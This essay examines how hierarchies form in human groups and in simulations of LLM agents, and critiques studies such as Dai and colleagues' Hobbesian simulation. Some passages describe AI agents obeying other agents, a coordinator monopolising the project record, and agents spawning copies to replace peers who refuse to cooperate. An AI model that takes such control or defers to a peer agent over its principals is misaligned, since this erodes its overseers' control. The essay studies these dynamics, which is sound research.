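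Johnson doubts that food shortage is the general reason why societies become more complex. His evidence comes partly from the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had one about every two weeks. The larger camp was 2.5 times as big but had around 7.6 times as many disputes. The ratio would be 6.3 if disputes rose in proportion to the number of pairs of people, and 7.4 if they rose in proportion to the number of pairs of extended families. Because the second figure is closer, Johnson concludes that families are the units that have to reach agreement.

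The evidence for that last step is thin because it comes from two sizes of camp, and all six ways of counting that Johnson tries give a ratio between 6.3 and 7.4. The data support the claim that disputes grow faster than the population, but they can't show which unit matters.

Counting families instead of individuals suggests how a group can grow without a leader. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, while nine extended families form only 36. If each family first settles matters among its own members, the families have far less to settle with each other. Johnson calls this a sequential hierarchy, though nobody commands anyone, and he admits he does not know how it works in detail. Some politically egalitarian groups in central Brazil gathered in villages of up to 1,400 people. Among the ten societies in his comparison whose largest political unit had 50 to 500 people, size did not predict at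 all how many kinds of political official a society had. Growing groups need to limit how many members must agree directly, and a leader is only one way to do that.

### When followers would pay for a leader

A group may also need someone to stop its members from shirking. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) models when self-interested people would pay a leader to do this. In the model, each member can contribute to a benefit that the whole group shares equally. Suppose that in a group of 20, each contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 1 and adds 2 to the shared benefit. The contributor gets back only 0.1, so nobody has a reason to contribute, although everyone would gain 1 if all of them did.

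Members could watch one another and punish shirkers. If all twenty members of a group watch each other, they make 380 checks a round, whereas a leader who watches the twenty makes only 20. Mutual monitoring also creates a new way to shirk, since members who contribute but leave the policing to others do better than those who police. As the group grows, fewer members police and cooperation collapses. A leader who receives a share of the output has a reason to keep monitoring.

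If each check lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05, Hooper and colleagues' formulas imply that the leader needs at least 2.5 percent of the output to make up for the checks. The members gain from having a leader as long as the leader's share stays below 50 percent. When several candidates compete and the members pick the one who asks for the smallest share, it falls to about 4.8 percent, which leaves the leader and every member with about 0.9 a round. If only one person is able to lead, that person can take nearly 50 percent and keep about 19 a round, while the members get almost nothing.

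The leader does the same work in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how easily the members could find a replacement. Hooper and colleagues show that a leader can also take extra, up to slightly less than the members would lose by revolting. Something similar happens when members have learned skills that are useful only under their current leader. AI agents could be in this position if all their tools and instructions were designed for one particular coordinator.

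### A river that moved

Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, found a case in which conflict and coordination theories of the state predict that states will form in different places. Around 2850 BCE, a river in southern Iraq broke its banks and changed course. Land along the old course produced almost nothing without irrigation, and the canals it now needed were so long that separate kin groups had to build them together. If states form to extract wealth, they should have formed where the river still flowed and there were harvests to tax, but if they form to coordinate, they should have formed where the river had left.

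The study divides the region into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and follows them through five archaeological periods from 3900 to 2700 BCE. It compares squares that lost the river with squares whose access to water stayed the same. Losing the river raised a square's chance of belonging to a state by 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 percent, and its chance of having a canal by 12 points. These were new states rather than old ones expanding into the countryside. The nearest city also became twice as likely to have records of tribute.

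The first rulers had no enforceable authority over individuals. They worked through the heads of kin groups, who organized the labour on the canals and passed on the tribute. Losing the river had an effect only in areas that were already densely settled, which suggests that elsewhere people often did better to become nomads than to form a state.

In this case a shortage did lead to government, apparently by making joint work necessary. So if a hierarchy appears among AI agents after their supplies run low, that alone would not support the conflict position. One would also have to know whether the agents could relieve the shortage by working together.

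However, the evidence for early state formation comes from one river shift, and conflict theorists could explain it differently. Allen and colleagues also found that cities near the abandoned riverbed were 11 percentage points more likely to build a defensive wall. They treat walls as a public service, but cities might have built them because they were fighting over the remaining water. Farmers may also have become easier to dominate, because anyone who controls the head of a canal can cut off the farms below it, which is much harder to do with a river. Allen and colleagues accept that many later states were extractive and that governments can come to use their enforcement power to exploit people.

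### How voluntary leadership turns into despotism

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, show how this could happen gradually. Their simulated people live on 50 patches of land and start without leaders. Each person inherits a preference for or against having a leader, and on every patch a random person among those in favour becomes the leader. People also inherit how much of the group's surplus they would keep as leader, and how much they would let a leader keep before moving to another patch. People who have more children pass their traits on to more of the next generation, and the traits occasionally mutate.

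The leader first benefits the group by raising its chance of producing a surplus. For a group of n people, that chance is exp(−γn), where a higher γ means that each added person lowers it more. In one set of runs, γ is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one, so a group of 20 succeeds 14 percent of the time without a leader and 82 percent of the time with one. Followers could let the leader keep about five-sixths of the surplus and still receive as much on average as they would without one. The preference for leaders therefore spreads without coercion. When γ without a leader is only 0.02, a leaderless group of 20 already succeeds 67 percent of the time, and the preference does not spread.

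Next, the surplus feeds a larger population. Groups grow from about 40 people to about 80, and followers crowd out the leaderless people on the same patch. Eventually, people there can no longer get by without a leader. If the surplus barely enlarges the group, leaderless people can return and the hierarchy collapses.

After that, the leader's share depends on how dangerous it is to leave. A leader who keeps more has more children, one of whom may lead the next generation, but risks losing followers, and a smaller group produces less. If moving is safe, people leave greedy leaders readily and generous leaders do better. If one in five people who move dies on the way, people who leave readily have fewer surviving descendants than those who tolerate more. Tolerance rises over the generations, and the share that leaders keep rises with it.

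Powers and Lehmann's model involves no fighting, but it leads to the same condition as Carneiro's theory, that people must have nowhere worth going. An experiment that only makes it harder for AI agents to leave therefore can't distinguish the effort-saving position from the conflict position, since both predict more domination. Removing the benefit of having a leader would be more informative, because Powers and Lehmann's model then predicts no hierarchy, while the conflict position still predicts one if there is something to seize.

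The model relies on inheritance over many generations, and AI agents don't have children. Powers and Lehmann expect learning to produce much the same outcome faster, but they did not simulate learning. Leaders may also lose their position. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) models groups that move between having no leader, a changing leader and a single long-term one. It points to the role of food storage and weapons, which let one individual control large amounts of resources.

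For a team of AI agents, the closest thing to stored food may be the record of the work. A team might start using a coordinator only to avoid duplicating work. If the coordinator gradually becomes the only agent with a complete record of the project, any agent that stops working with it loses access to that record. This makes it harder to leave, even though nobody intended that.

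## The case that groups can hold hierarchy down

The conflict and effort-saving positions both explain why people come to accept a ruler, but anthropologists who study egalitarian groups describe people who notice when someone is becoming a ruler and stop them. On this view, hierarchy is one of several possible outcomes, and equality lasts only while group members keep defending it.

### How followers can dominate a leader

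The best-known version of this view is the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). Boehm assumes that humans, like the other great apes, tend to form dominance hierarchies, and that some individuals will always try to get to the top. But people also resent being dominated, and they outnumber the person trying to dominate them. When they join together to keep that person down, Boehm calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, which is still a hierarchy but has the ordinary members on top.

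Boehm surveyed ethnographic reports on 48 small-scale societies to see how people hold hierarchy down. They gossip about a leader who gives orders, criticize or mock him to his face, or ignore what he says. If that fails, they pick another leader, move away or drive him out, and some groups kill him.

The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded both ridicule and killing as sanctions among the !Kung. When a hunter brings home a large animal, everyone complains about how thin it is, which keeps him from thinking of himself as a chief. In one camp, the men shot a man who had killed repeatedly with poisoned arrows. After he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared the responsibility and no single person had to fear revenge.

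Hobbes starts from the same fact, that others can always combine against the strongest, and concludes that people need a sovereign, whereas the societies Boehm describes use this ability to combine to live without one. Hobbes expected allies to fall out once their enemy had gone, but the members of these societies seldom need a lasting alliance. Each member loses almost nothing by mocking someone who tries to dominate, and the mockery comes early, when that person has little power to strike back.

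Boehm writes that "potentially explosive political tension" seems to be part of this arrangement, in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation* reproduces. His survey shows that groups in many places punish would-be rulers. But the sample was not random, and many ethnographers were writing about other things, so the survey can't show how often groups try this or how often they succeed.

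### Foragers with little to withhold

James Woodburn, in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), puts more weight on how people get their food. In what he calls an immediate-return system, people eat what they hunt or gather within a few days, and they use simple tools that anyone can make. In a delayed-return system, people hold assets such as boats, large nets or stored food, which somebody has to look after and can refuse to share. His examples of immediate-return societies include the Hadza of Tanzania.

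According to P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*, people in immediate-return societies share food with everyone present on the day they get it, so nobody gains power by withholding it. They also move often and own little, so they can easily leave a camp. Hadza men all have lethal weapons, and a bully risks being shot in his sleep.

Woodburn thinks equality has to be maintained under these conditions. In text quoted on the P2P Foundation page, he writes that these societies "systematically eliminate distinctions" of wealth, power and status. He makes an exception for distinctions between the sexes, which vary from one society to another, but adds that women have far more independence than in most delayed-return societies. A group of men can keep one another equal without protecting women in the same way, so it matters who belongs to the coalition.

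Hawkes, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, notes that all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies even though they have no wealth to accumulate, which is a reason to doubt that a lack of wealth is enough to prevent hierarchy. A simulation in which agents cannot store anything might therefore still produce a ranking if they can fight over who eats first.

Foragers also differ from one another. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes a tradition that treated equality as the universal result of foraging and then assumed that early human ancestors lived the same way. It distinguishes between weak equality, which comes from moving around, and strong equality, which people uphold through sharing and levelling norms. An experimenter could test which kind a population of agents has by letting the agents start to store food. Weak equality should disappear once an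 agent has a store worth controlling, while strong equality should survive for at least a while.

### Managing a shared resource without a ruler

Foraging bands are small and have little to manage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had more at stake, including Swiss villages with shared pastures and Spanish farmers with shared canals. Some had kept a common-pool resource going for centuries without either dividing it up or handing it to a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compares them with communities that failed and derives eight design principles:

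1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a family could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed over the winter.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
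6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities let the users make their own rules.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones, each of which handles its own affairs.

In Ostrom's cases the users share the enforcement power that Hobbes gave to a sovereign, and fairly small penalties can be enough if monitoring is good. In Borah's simulated pool, for instance, an agent that takes $3 too much gains 1 in payoff. If the others notice every time, any fine above 1 makes this unprofitable. If they notice half the time, the fine has to exceed 2, and if they notice one time in ten, it has to exceed 10.

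Ostrom's cases also weaken Hooper and colleagues' argument that monitoring becomes too burdensome without a leader. Mutual monitoring takes little effort when the work itself brings the right two people together. Suppose twenty farmers take turns using a canal. Each has a reason to show up on time and make sure the previous farmer stops, so the monitoring happens at the twenty handovers and nobody makes a special trip.

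A community could follow all eight principles and still have rich and poor members, because the principles are about preserving a resource. Where canal water came with the land, for example, a farmer with more land got more water. The third and fourth principles do limit authority, because the people who enforce the rules have to answer to those who live under them.

### Societies that changed with the seasons

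The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that many societies moved back and forth between hierarchy and equality, some of them every year. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described chiefs among the Nambikwara of Brazil who gave orders to small foraging bands in the dry season. In the rainy season, when people gathered in larger villages to garden, the same chiefs could only persuade and mediate. Some Inuit groups lived under the authority of a senior man in the summer, when families dispersed, and shared much more equally in large winter houses.

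On the North American Plains, several nations appointed a police force for the annual buffalo hunt. The police could whip people who endangered the hunt or destroy their property, but their powers ended with the season. Different groups supplied the police from year to year, so a group that policed the hunt one summer might be under another group's authority the next.

Graeber and Wengrow conclude that people who regularly lived under both hierarchy and equality knew that neither was inevitable. They suggest that most societies later got stuck in one because people lost three freedoms: to move away, to disobey, and to create new social arrangements.

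Carneiro's war leader keeps a little more power after each emergency. The Plains police did not, partly because the role rotated and partly because the camps broke up after the hunt, leaving nobody to police. Dissolving a team of AI agents at the end of a project could have the same effect, whereas a team that goes straight on to the next project gives its coordinator a chance to keep the role.

Observers recorded these seasonal changes in recent centuries, so they are weak evidence about prehistory. Archaeologists can tell that people gathered at a monument for part of the year, but it is much harder to tell who gave the orders there.

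### House sizes over ten thousand years

Two 2025 studies use house size as a measure of wealth to test how common equality was in the past. They draw on a project whose full database covers over 53,000 residential buildings, according to the Santa Fe Institute. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, use 47,019 houses from 1,173 sites with at least five houses each. They calculate a Gini coefficient for each site and date the site relative to when farming became common in its area.

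| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

The main increase in inequality came about 1,500 years after farming began. Small settlements outside any larger system kept a Gini coefficient near 0.25 whether or not they farmed. Almost all of the increase occurred in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy of larger and smaller places. The Gini was typically about 0.10 higher in the largest settlements than in the smallest.

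Kohler and colleagues link this to population growth. Good land ran short, and some settlements grew much larger than others. Poorer households then had fewer alternatives to working for richer ones, much as in Carneiro's circumscription theory. People who moved to a large settlement also left behind neighbours they knew well and the customs that had kept anyone from getting too far ahead. The loss of those customs is an inference, because the houses are evidence that inequality rose but not that people had stopped ridiculing the rich.

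These results fit Graeber and Wengrow's claim that equality had an important place in early history. But Kohler and colleagues also find a long, mostly cumulative increase in inequality in most parts of the world, which counts against any suggestion that inequality was rare or isolated.

In *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025) use nearly the same sites to ask whether large scale makes inequality inevitable. Among sites with at least 50 houses, the number of levels in a society's political hierarchy accounts for 27 percent of the variation in the Gini. Adding a measure of how autocratic the government was raises this to 42 percent. The sample includes 29 leading settlements, mostly cities, that had collective government and belonged to societies with three or more levels. Only two were more unequal than expected for an autocratic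 city of the same rank. The relatively equal ones include Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley.

The effect of government on inequality is less certain than the effect of scale. Specialists scored each government partly by its architecture, so if they counted a palace as a sign of autocracy, the scoring itself produced some of the link between autocracy and unequal houses. Kohler and colleagues found that centralized government was associated with more inequality in Europe but less among early farmers worldwide.

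Feinman and colleagues also find that the most unequal cities were mainly in regions with herd animals and metals, which rulers can accumulate without relying on many workers. Collective governments depended more on their people's labour, which may have given the people some power over the government.

Both studies measure holdings, but authority can develop differently. Kohler and colleagues find that iron smelting was associated with smaller differences between houses, possibly because iron made tools and weapons cheap enough for ordinary people. Turchin and colleagues link iron to larger states with more levels of command, so the same technology may have strengthened chains of command while narrowing the gap in wealth.

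### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the strongest argument that levelling fails as groups grow. His *Political Parties* (1911) examined European socialist parties and unions, whose members believed in equality and elected their leaders. Thousands of members cannot debate every decision, so they choose delegates. The delegates become experts in budgets and procedure and gain control of the party's money and newspapers, while most members lack the time and knowledge to check on them. Eventually the leaders depend on their posts for a living and start to avoid anything that might endanger the organization, including the radical action it was founded for. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, meaning rule by a few.

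The argument is a serious problem for Boehm because none of the steps it describes looks like domination. The others can mock a hunter who boasts, but a treasurer who knows the accounts better than anyone else is just being helpful. By the time the members object, they may need the treasurer's cooperation to find out what is going on.

Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, tested Michels's law on wikis, websites that volunteers write together. The law seems unlikely to hold there, since almost anyone can edit a wiki and there is no limit on the number of administrators, who can delete pages and block users. Shaw and Hill took the top one percent, by number of contributors, of 76,473 wikis hosted by the company Wikia. After removing those with corrupted data, they followed the remaining 683 week by week until April 2010.

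They tested three predictions: as a wiki grows, it becomes less likely to appoint new administrators, its administrators do more of the editing on policy pages, and they undo more of the work of experienced contributors. With a wiki's activity and current number of administrators held constant, doubling the number of contributors lowered the odds of an appointment in a given week by about 14 percent. Administrators' editing of policy pages and their reversals of experienced contributors' work both increased, but only by about 2 and 3 percent, respectively, for each doubling.

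The effects are in the direction Michels predicted in all three tests, though the last two are tiny. For a typical wiki they amount to a fraction of an edit per week, and Shaw and Hill say that members might not notice. The wikis were open to contributors, but they did not start out equal, because the software already gave administrators powers that others lacked. The study is therefore evidence that an existing elite becomes more closed as a group grows, not that a group of equals produces an elite.

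Evidence from wikis also raises doubt about whether easy exit restrains leaders. Contributors can leave a wiki with almost no effort, yet administrators still consolidated their position. Shaw and Hill cite earlier work predicting that easy exit makes voluntary groups less democratic, presumably because dissatisfied members leave instead of fighting. But in Powers and Lehmann's model, easy exit restrains leaders. These views can be reconciled, because leaders in the model lose output when followers go, while a wiki administrator may lose very little when one contributor quits.

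Several studies have found exceptions to the iron law of oligarchy. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined an American printers' union in which two lasting parties competed for office. Members who disliked the leadership could join an existing opposition, and officers had less reason to hold on to their posts because they could return to a well-paid trade. In *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), Konieczny followed the development of one important Wikipedia policy and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy.

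Shaw and Hill acknowledge that some of their wikis were more democratic than others. They warn against studying only organizations already known to be democratic, since that hides how unusual these are. The wikis and the printers suggest that Michels described a common tendency that particular institutions can hold back. The evidence does not support calling this tendency a law or treating the printers' union as typical.

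### What levelling needs, and whether AI agents have it

Before members can resist domination, they have to notice it. In a foraging camp, everyone sees it. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the program adds a robbery only to the memories of the robber and the victim, so the other seven agents have no record of it. Posts on an open forum are public, but each agent reads only some of them. The kind of power Michels described is even harder to notice, because an agent that receives an incomplete summary from a coordinator cannot tell what is missing.

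Weaker agents also have to be able to band together easily. Under Dai and colleagues' rules, each robbery involves one robber and one victim, and the odds depend only on the strength of those two, so weaker agents cannot defend one another. If agents can message each other freely, they can agree on a joint refusal in a few messages. Copies of one model might not even need the messages, since they are likely to react to the same evidence in the same way. But if one copy is inclined to obey, the others probably are too.

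Refusing a leader requires a motive as well as an opportunity. The people Boehm describes resent being bossed around. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about resisting tyrants, but developers then train them to be helpful and follow instructions, and they may obey other agents as a result. Even where agents can refuse or leave, doing so has little effect on a leader that doesn't need them. Unlike a chief whose band walks off, an agent with the budget and permission to start new copies can replace any agent that stops cooperating.

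Finally, members have to remember who did what. People in a small band remember an offence for years because they gossip about it, while Dai and colleagues' agents soon lose track of offences. A shared log would give agents a much longer memory, provided that they read it and that the agent in charge cannot change the entries about itself.

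## Whether the agents or the rules of the simulation produce the hierarchy

In Dai and colleagues' simulation, nine agents that start out independent end up under a single ruler. The designers' rules about submission would produce this result with almost any agents, so the simulation isn't direct evidence for the conflict position, even though the agents fight over food and land until the losers submit. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of research on how AI agents behave, nevertheless treats the result as a sign that LLM agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience".

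### Nine agents under one sovereign

Each day, an agent can farm, trade, rob or donate. The target of a robbery either resists or concedes, and an agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate. The superior may then take any amount of the subordinate's food or land and is supposed to protect the subordinate from other robbers. Dai and colleagues call this agreement a social contract. They call the population a commonwealth once every agent is under the same sovereign, either directly or through a chain of superiors.

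All four baseline runs ended in a commonwealth. In the run that the paper shows day by day, this took 21 days. The paper also compares behaviour before and after the sovereign emerged, averaged over 85 runs with various settings:

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| Robbery that the target resisted | 0.312 | 0.010 |
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Trade offers | 0.132 | 0.228 |
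| Accepted trades | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Dai and colleagues then varied the agents. Making them more aggressive or more covetous had little effect, and neither did using 5 or 15 agents instead of nine. But the less the agents remembered, the longer they took to form a commonwealth (a correlation of −0.38). Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average, and some populations never formed one. Erasing an agent's memory whenever it became a superior or a subordinate also increased the time, from 21 days to 36.

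The other setting that mattered was Top-p, which limits a model to its more likely responses. The model can give any response at 1 and only the most likely one at 0. With Top-p at 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and lower values delayed or prevented the commonwealth. With Top-p close to 1, some agents chose actions that did not exist, such as "party" and "inherit".

### Why the rules lead to one ruler

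Submission in this world is permanent, and an agent can have only one superior. If a superior submits to another agent, its subordinates also come under that agent. Suppose agents A and B have three followers each and C has none. If B submits to A, B and its three followers come under A, and only A and C are still independent.

The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise. Once only one remains, it has nobody to submit to. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave. As long as independent agents keep robbing one another and sometimes concede, a single sovereign is the only absorbing state, and the population will reach it if the simulation runs long enough.

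A rough calculation, which is not in Dai and colleagues' paper, shows that agents could end up under one sovereign in about three weeks by submitting at random, without fearing death or remembering past defeats. Nine agents need eight submissions to end up under one sovereign. Suppose that on any day with at least two independent agents, there is a 40 percent chance that one submits to another. Each submission then takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 days on average, and all eight take 20 days. The 40 percent is invented and was chosen to land near the 21 days in the paper, so the match is no evidence that the real agents behaved this way.

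The chance of a submission probably changes over time, because nine independent agents form 36 pairs and the last two form only one. If every pair were equally likely to end in submission on a given day, the population would be divided between two rival rulers for 56 percent of the time it took to reach a single ruler. It would reach a single ruler even if the chance were constant, so how the number of independent agents falls over time is more informative about the agents than the fact that it reaches one.

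Dai and colleagues point out that the agents' traits made little difference, and conclude that the result does not depend on particular settings. But traits would also make little difference if the simulation had an absorbing state, which it cannot leave once it enters. To test whether the rules are responsible, they would have had to change the rules of submission, but they report varying only the agents, their memory or their number.

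### How much of the peace comes from the rules

Under the simulation's rules, a subordinate cannot refuse when its superior robs it, so these robberies never count as resisted. The rules therefore cause part of the fall in resisted robbery.

The prompts also limit whom an agent may rob. They forbid subordinates to act against their superior. One line seems to rule out robbing subordinates at all, although another lets subordinates target members of their own group. An agent that followed the stricter line would have nobody to rob once everyone except the sovereign was a subordinate. The sovereign can still rob its subordinates, but according to the prompt it gains no fame from it. These restrictions probably explain part of the overall fall in robbery.

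Farming and trade had to take up a larger share of actions once robbery fell, because the three shares add up to one. If the agents had stopped robbing and divided their remaining actions in the same proportions as before, farming would have risen to about 0.76 and trade to about 0.21. The observed shares are 0.737 and 0.228. Agents became no more willing to accept one another's offers (the acceptance rate went from 33 to 30 percent), although Dai and colleagues write of "flourishing mutual trade".

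It is also unclear whether the sovereign kept the peace. Under its prompt, a superior should protect its subordinates and may punish those who rob them, but none of the four actions is for protecting or punishing anyone. The most a superior can do is rob the offender. A powerful agent can also make things worse. In Borah's study of eleven models sharing a common pool, adding a dominant agent lowered the survival rate by 65 percent on average.

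### What the agents contributed

The rules cannot produce a sovereign if the agents always resist, and in some settings the agents resisted for a very long time. If forgetful agents take 90 days to make eight submissions, the daily chance of a submission is about 9 percent instead of 40. After 60 days, they would have made only about five of the eight on average, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that these agents reject rulers. The agents' behaviour therefore affects how fast a hierarchy forms, which can determine whether one forms before the experiment ends.

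However, the effect of memory may come from the prompt. Dai and colleagues tell agents being robbed that they would not want to concede to someone they have never lost to, and that conceding is the better choice only after many losses to the same agent. An agent that remembers only one day has no record of many losses, so it resists if it follows this advice. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the result fits their prompts. The result is evidence that GPT-3.5 followed an instruction about defeats, but it doesn't show whether remembered defeats would create ranks without that instruction.

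When a low Top-p limited the model to its more likely responses, the agents robbed and resisted, so submission must have come mostly from its less likely ones. Occasional concessions add up until one agent rules everyone only because submission is permanent. Dai and colleagues suggest that the agents with a low Top-p might also have formed a commonwealth if the simulation had run longer.

The prompts also account for much of the early fighting. They describe the agents as covetous, suspicious of others and eager for glory, which covers all three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel, and add that no ethical considerations restrain them. An agent with less than one unit of food is told that it has to rob. Dai and colleagues attribute the absence of donations to instructions like these. The agents also have no action for talking to one another. Dai and colleagues claim only that the pattern "can arise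 from our prompt-engineered drives and constraints", which is a much weaker claim than the survey's.

Another simulation offers better evidence that the choice of model matters. In Emergence World, built by the startup Emergence AI, agents live in a town where they can work, vote and make laws. The company ran five simulations, each controlled by a different model (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*). All five started the same way, and nothing enforced the rules. The outcomes ranged from stable government by discussion to the death of the entire population, and all ten agents in the world run by the model Grok died within four days (*Guardrails Between Agents*, 2026). Each model was run only once, though, so some of the difference could be luck.

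### Rankings among agents that have read nothing

If LLM agents formed hierarchies only because of human writing, agents that had never seen human writing should not form them. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained such agents using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to favour actions that earn a higher score. Each population had six agents, each with its own neural network.

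In every episode, the program paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round of the game of Chicken. An agent can play hawk, which means claiming the prize, or dove, which means yielding. Its score depends on what both of them do:

| Own move | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 0 | −2 |
| Hawk | 5 | −10 |

The populations settled into rankings in which one member of a pair usually claimed the prize and the other yielded. The 300 populations produced 248 different patterns of dominance. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

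The rules favour inequality here as well. If both agents play dove, either can gain 5 by switching to hawk, and if both play hawk, either can cut its loss from 10 to 2 by switching to dove. So the only stable outcomes are those in which one plays hawk and the other plays dove. Taking turns would be fair, giving each agent an average of 1.5, but an agent sees only who its opponent is, so it cannot know whose turn it is.

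But the rules do not explain why the pairs form a ranking. Six agents form 15 pairs, which can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns of dominance. Only 720 of these, about 2 percent, are straight rankings. In the experiment, 231 of the 248 patterns were straight rankings, so the result in one pair must have affected the results in others. Probably, an agent that learns to claim against some opponents becomes more inclined to claim against the rest, much like the early winners in Bonabeau and colleagues' model.

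Which agents end up on top seems to be a matter of luck. Rachum and colleagues found close to 230 different rankings across about 280 populations, roughly the number expected if all 720 possible rankings were equally likely.

They also tested what keeps a ranking in place. Dominance weakened as they added more frequent random errors to what the agents saw of their opponents' identities. When they put two trained agents into a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers mostly learned the old ranking. Even among themselves, the newcomers reproduced a median of 80 percent of the original relationships, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Rankings can therefore survive the replacement of most members, because the remaining agents punish any agent that claims out of turn. The way agents learn also matters, since ranks became unstable in preliminary experiments with faster learning.

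These results show that ranking does not require human text. They are weaker evidence about authority, since the dominant agents get the prize but give no instructions. They also don't show whether scarcity matters, because the agents need nothing to keep going and the experiments never varied the prize.

### Authority when agents need one another

Ji and colleagues compared two versions of a world in which 18 agents divide their labour among three goods and each agent needs all three. In one version, everyone was equally good at producing all three goods. In the other, each of the two clans and the group of agents without a clan was best at producing a different good. The agents and prompts stayed the same, so differences between the versions are evidence about the environment's effect.

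Authority was unequal whether agents had equal or different skills, but more clearly so when skills differed. This fits the effort-saving position, which predicts more hierarchy when work is harder to coordinate. Different agents also seemed to hold authority in the two cases. Clan members who felt close to others in their community had more authority when skills were equal, but not when skills differed.

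The evidence for the link is weak, however. Its coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.11 and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how many proposals an agent made. In the paper's comparison of three models, the coefficient is between 0.07 and 0.11 and is not significant for two of them. The comparison also gives identical figures, to three decimal places, for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on several measures. Separate simulations with different models are unlikely to produce such matches, so the apparent agreement between those two is poor evidence that the results hold across models.

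Ji and colleagues test a theory by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong about rural China, in which people's obligations weaken with social distance. They left Fei's theory out of the prompts but included a lot of other social theory. Every round, the agents rate one another's actions for how much respect they show and whether they look like attempts to command or submit. They then judge one another's conduct morally and update a score of how much they trust each member of their community. When planning for the next round, they receive a list that sorts the others into allies, neutral agents and adversaries. The researchers also fixed clan membership and the initial trust scores, so the greater cooperation within clans is not very surprising.

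Ji and colleagues checked how much these additions mattered by running agents without the ratings, moral judgements and trust scores. The average authority score fell by 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and by 39 percent for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of proposals addressed to other agents dropped from 44 to 14 percent. Some of the fall in authority results from how the score is defined, because agents that propose nothing to others score zero.

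They take the drop as a sign that authority comes from the design of the agents' reasoning rather than from habits the models picked up in training. That is plausible, but it also means the designers supplied much of what made the agents try to influence one another. With the simpler prompts, the DeepSeek agents mostly planned their own work. The hierarchy in this simulation therefore depends on the prompts as well as the environment and the model. A company that prompts its agents to think about their standing might get more hierarchy than one that only gives them tasks.

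### The problem of imitation

Even with plainer prompts, an LLM agent draws on what it learned from human writing, which includes *Leviathan* and many stories about kings and bosses. If it submits after losing several fights, it may be reacting to its situation or continuing a familiar story. Dai and colleagues' prompts make that story easy to recognize by using words such as "commonwealth", "glory" and "subordinate".

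Models reproduce some human responses to rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models talk to each other in roles of unequal status, such as principal and teacher. The researchers measured persuasion and compliance with unsafe requests, among other things, and found key effects known from human conversations, though with some variation. Vijjini says in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that the models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". Because the researchers assigned the roles, the study is evidence about how models act within a hierarchy, but not about whether they would create one.

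Ji and colleagues argue that a general tendency to be agreeable cannot explain their results, because members of one clan largely ignored the other clan's proposals. But rivalry between clans is common in human writing, and they accept that they cannot fully rule out an influence from the training data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that agents in such simulations may amplify social biases in their training data and differ too little from one another. It also treats how to validate these simulations as an open question.

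Imitation is a serious flaw in a simulation meant to test Hobbes's theory, because the theory was already in the model's training text. A simulation can still be useful for forecasting how LLM agents will behave, since the agents that companies deploy have learned from similar text and may imitate it in the same way. But imitation can depend on wording. Agents that defer to a "superior" in a world of robbers might not defer to a "scheduler" in a software team, even if the two have the same powers.

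### The missing experiment

Researchers could separate the effects of the agents from those of the rules by running Dai and colleagues' world in four versions, combining either permanent or revocable submission with either LLM or random agents. The random agents should rob, concede and farm as often as the LLM agents do on average, but regardless of who the other agent is or what has happened before.

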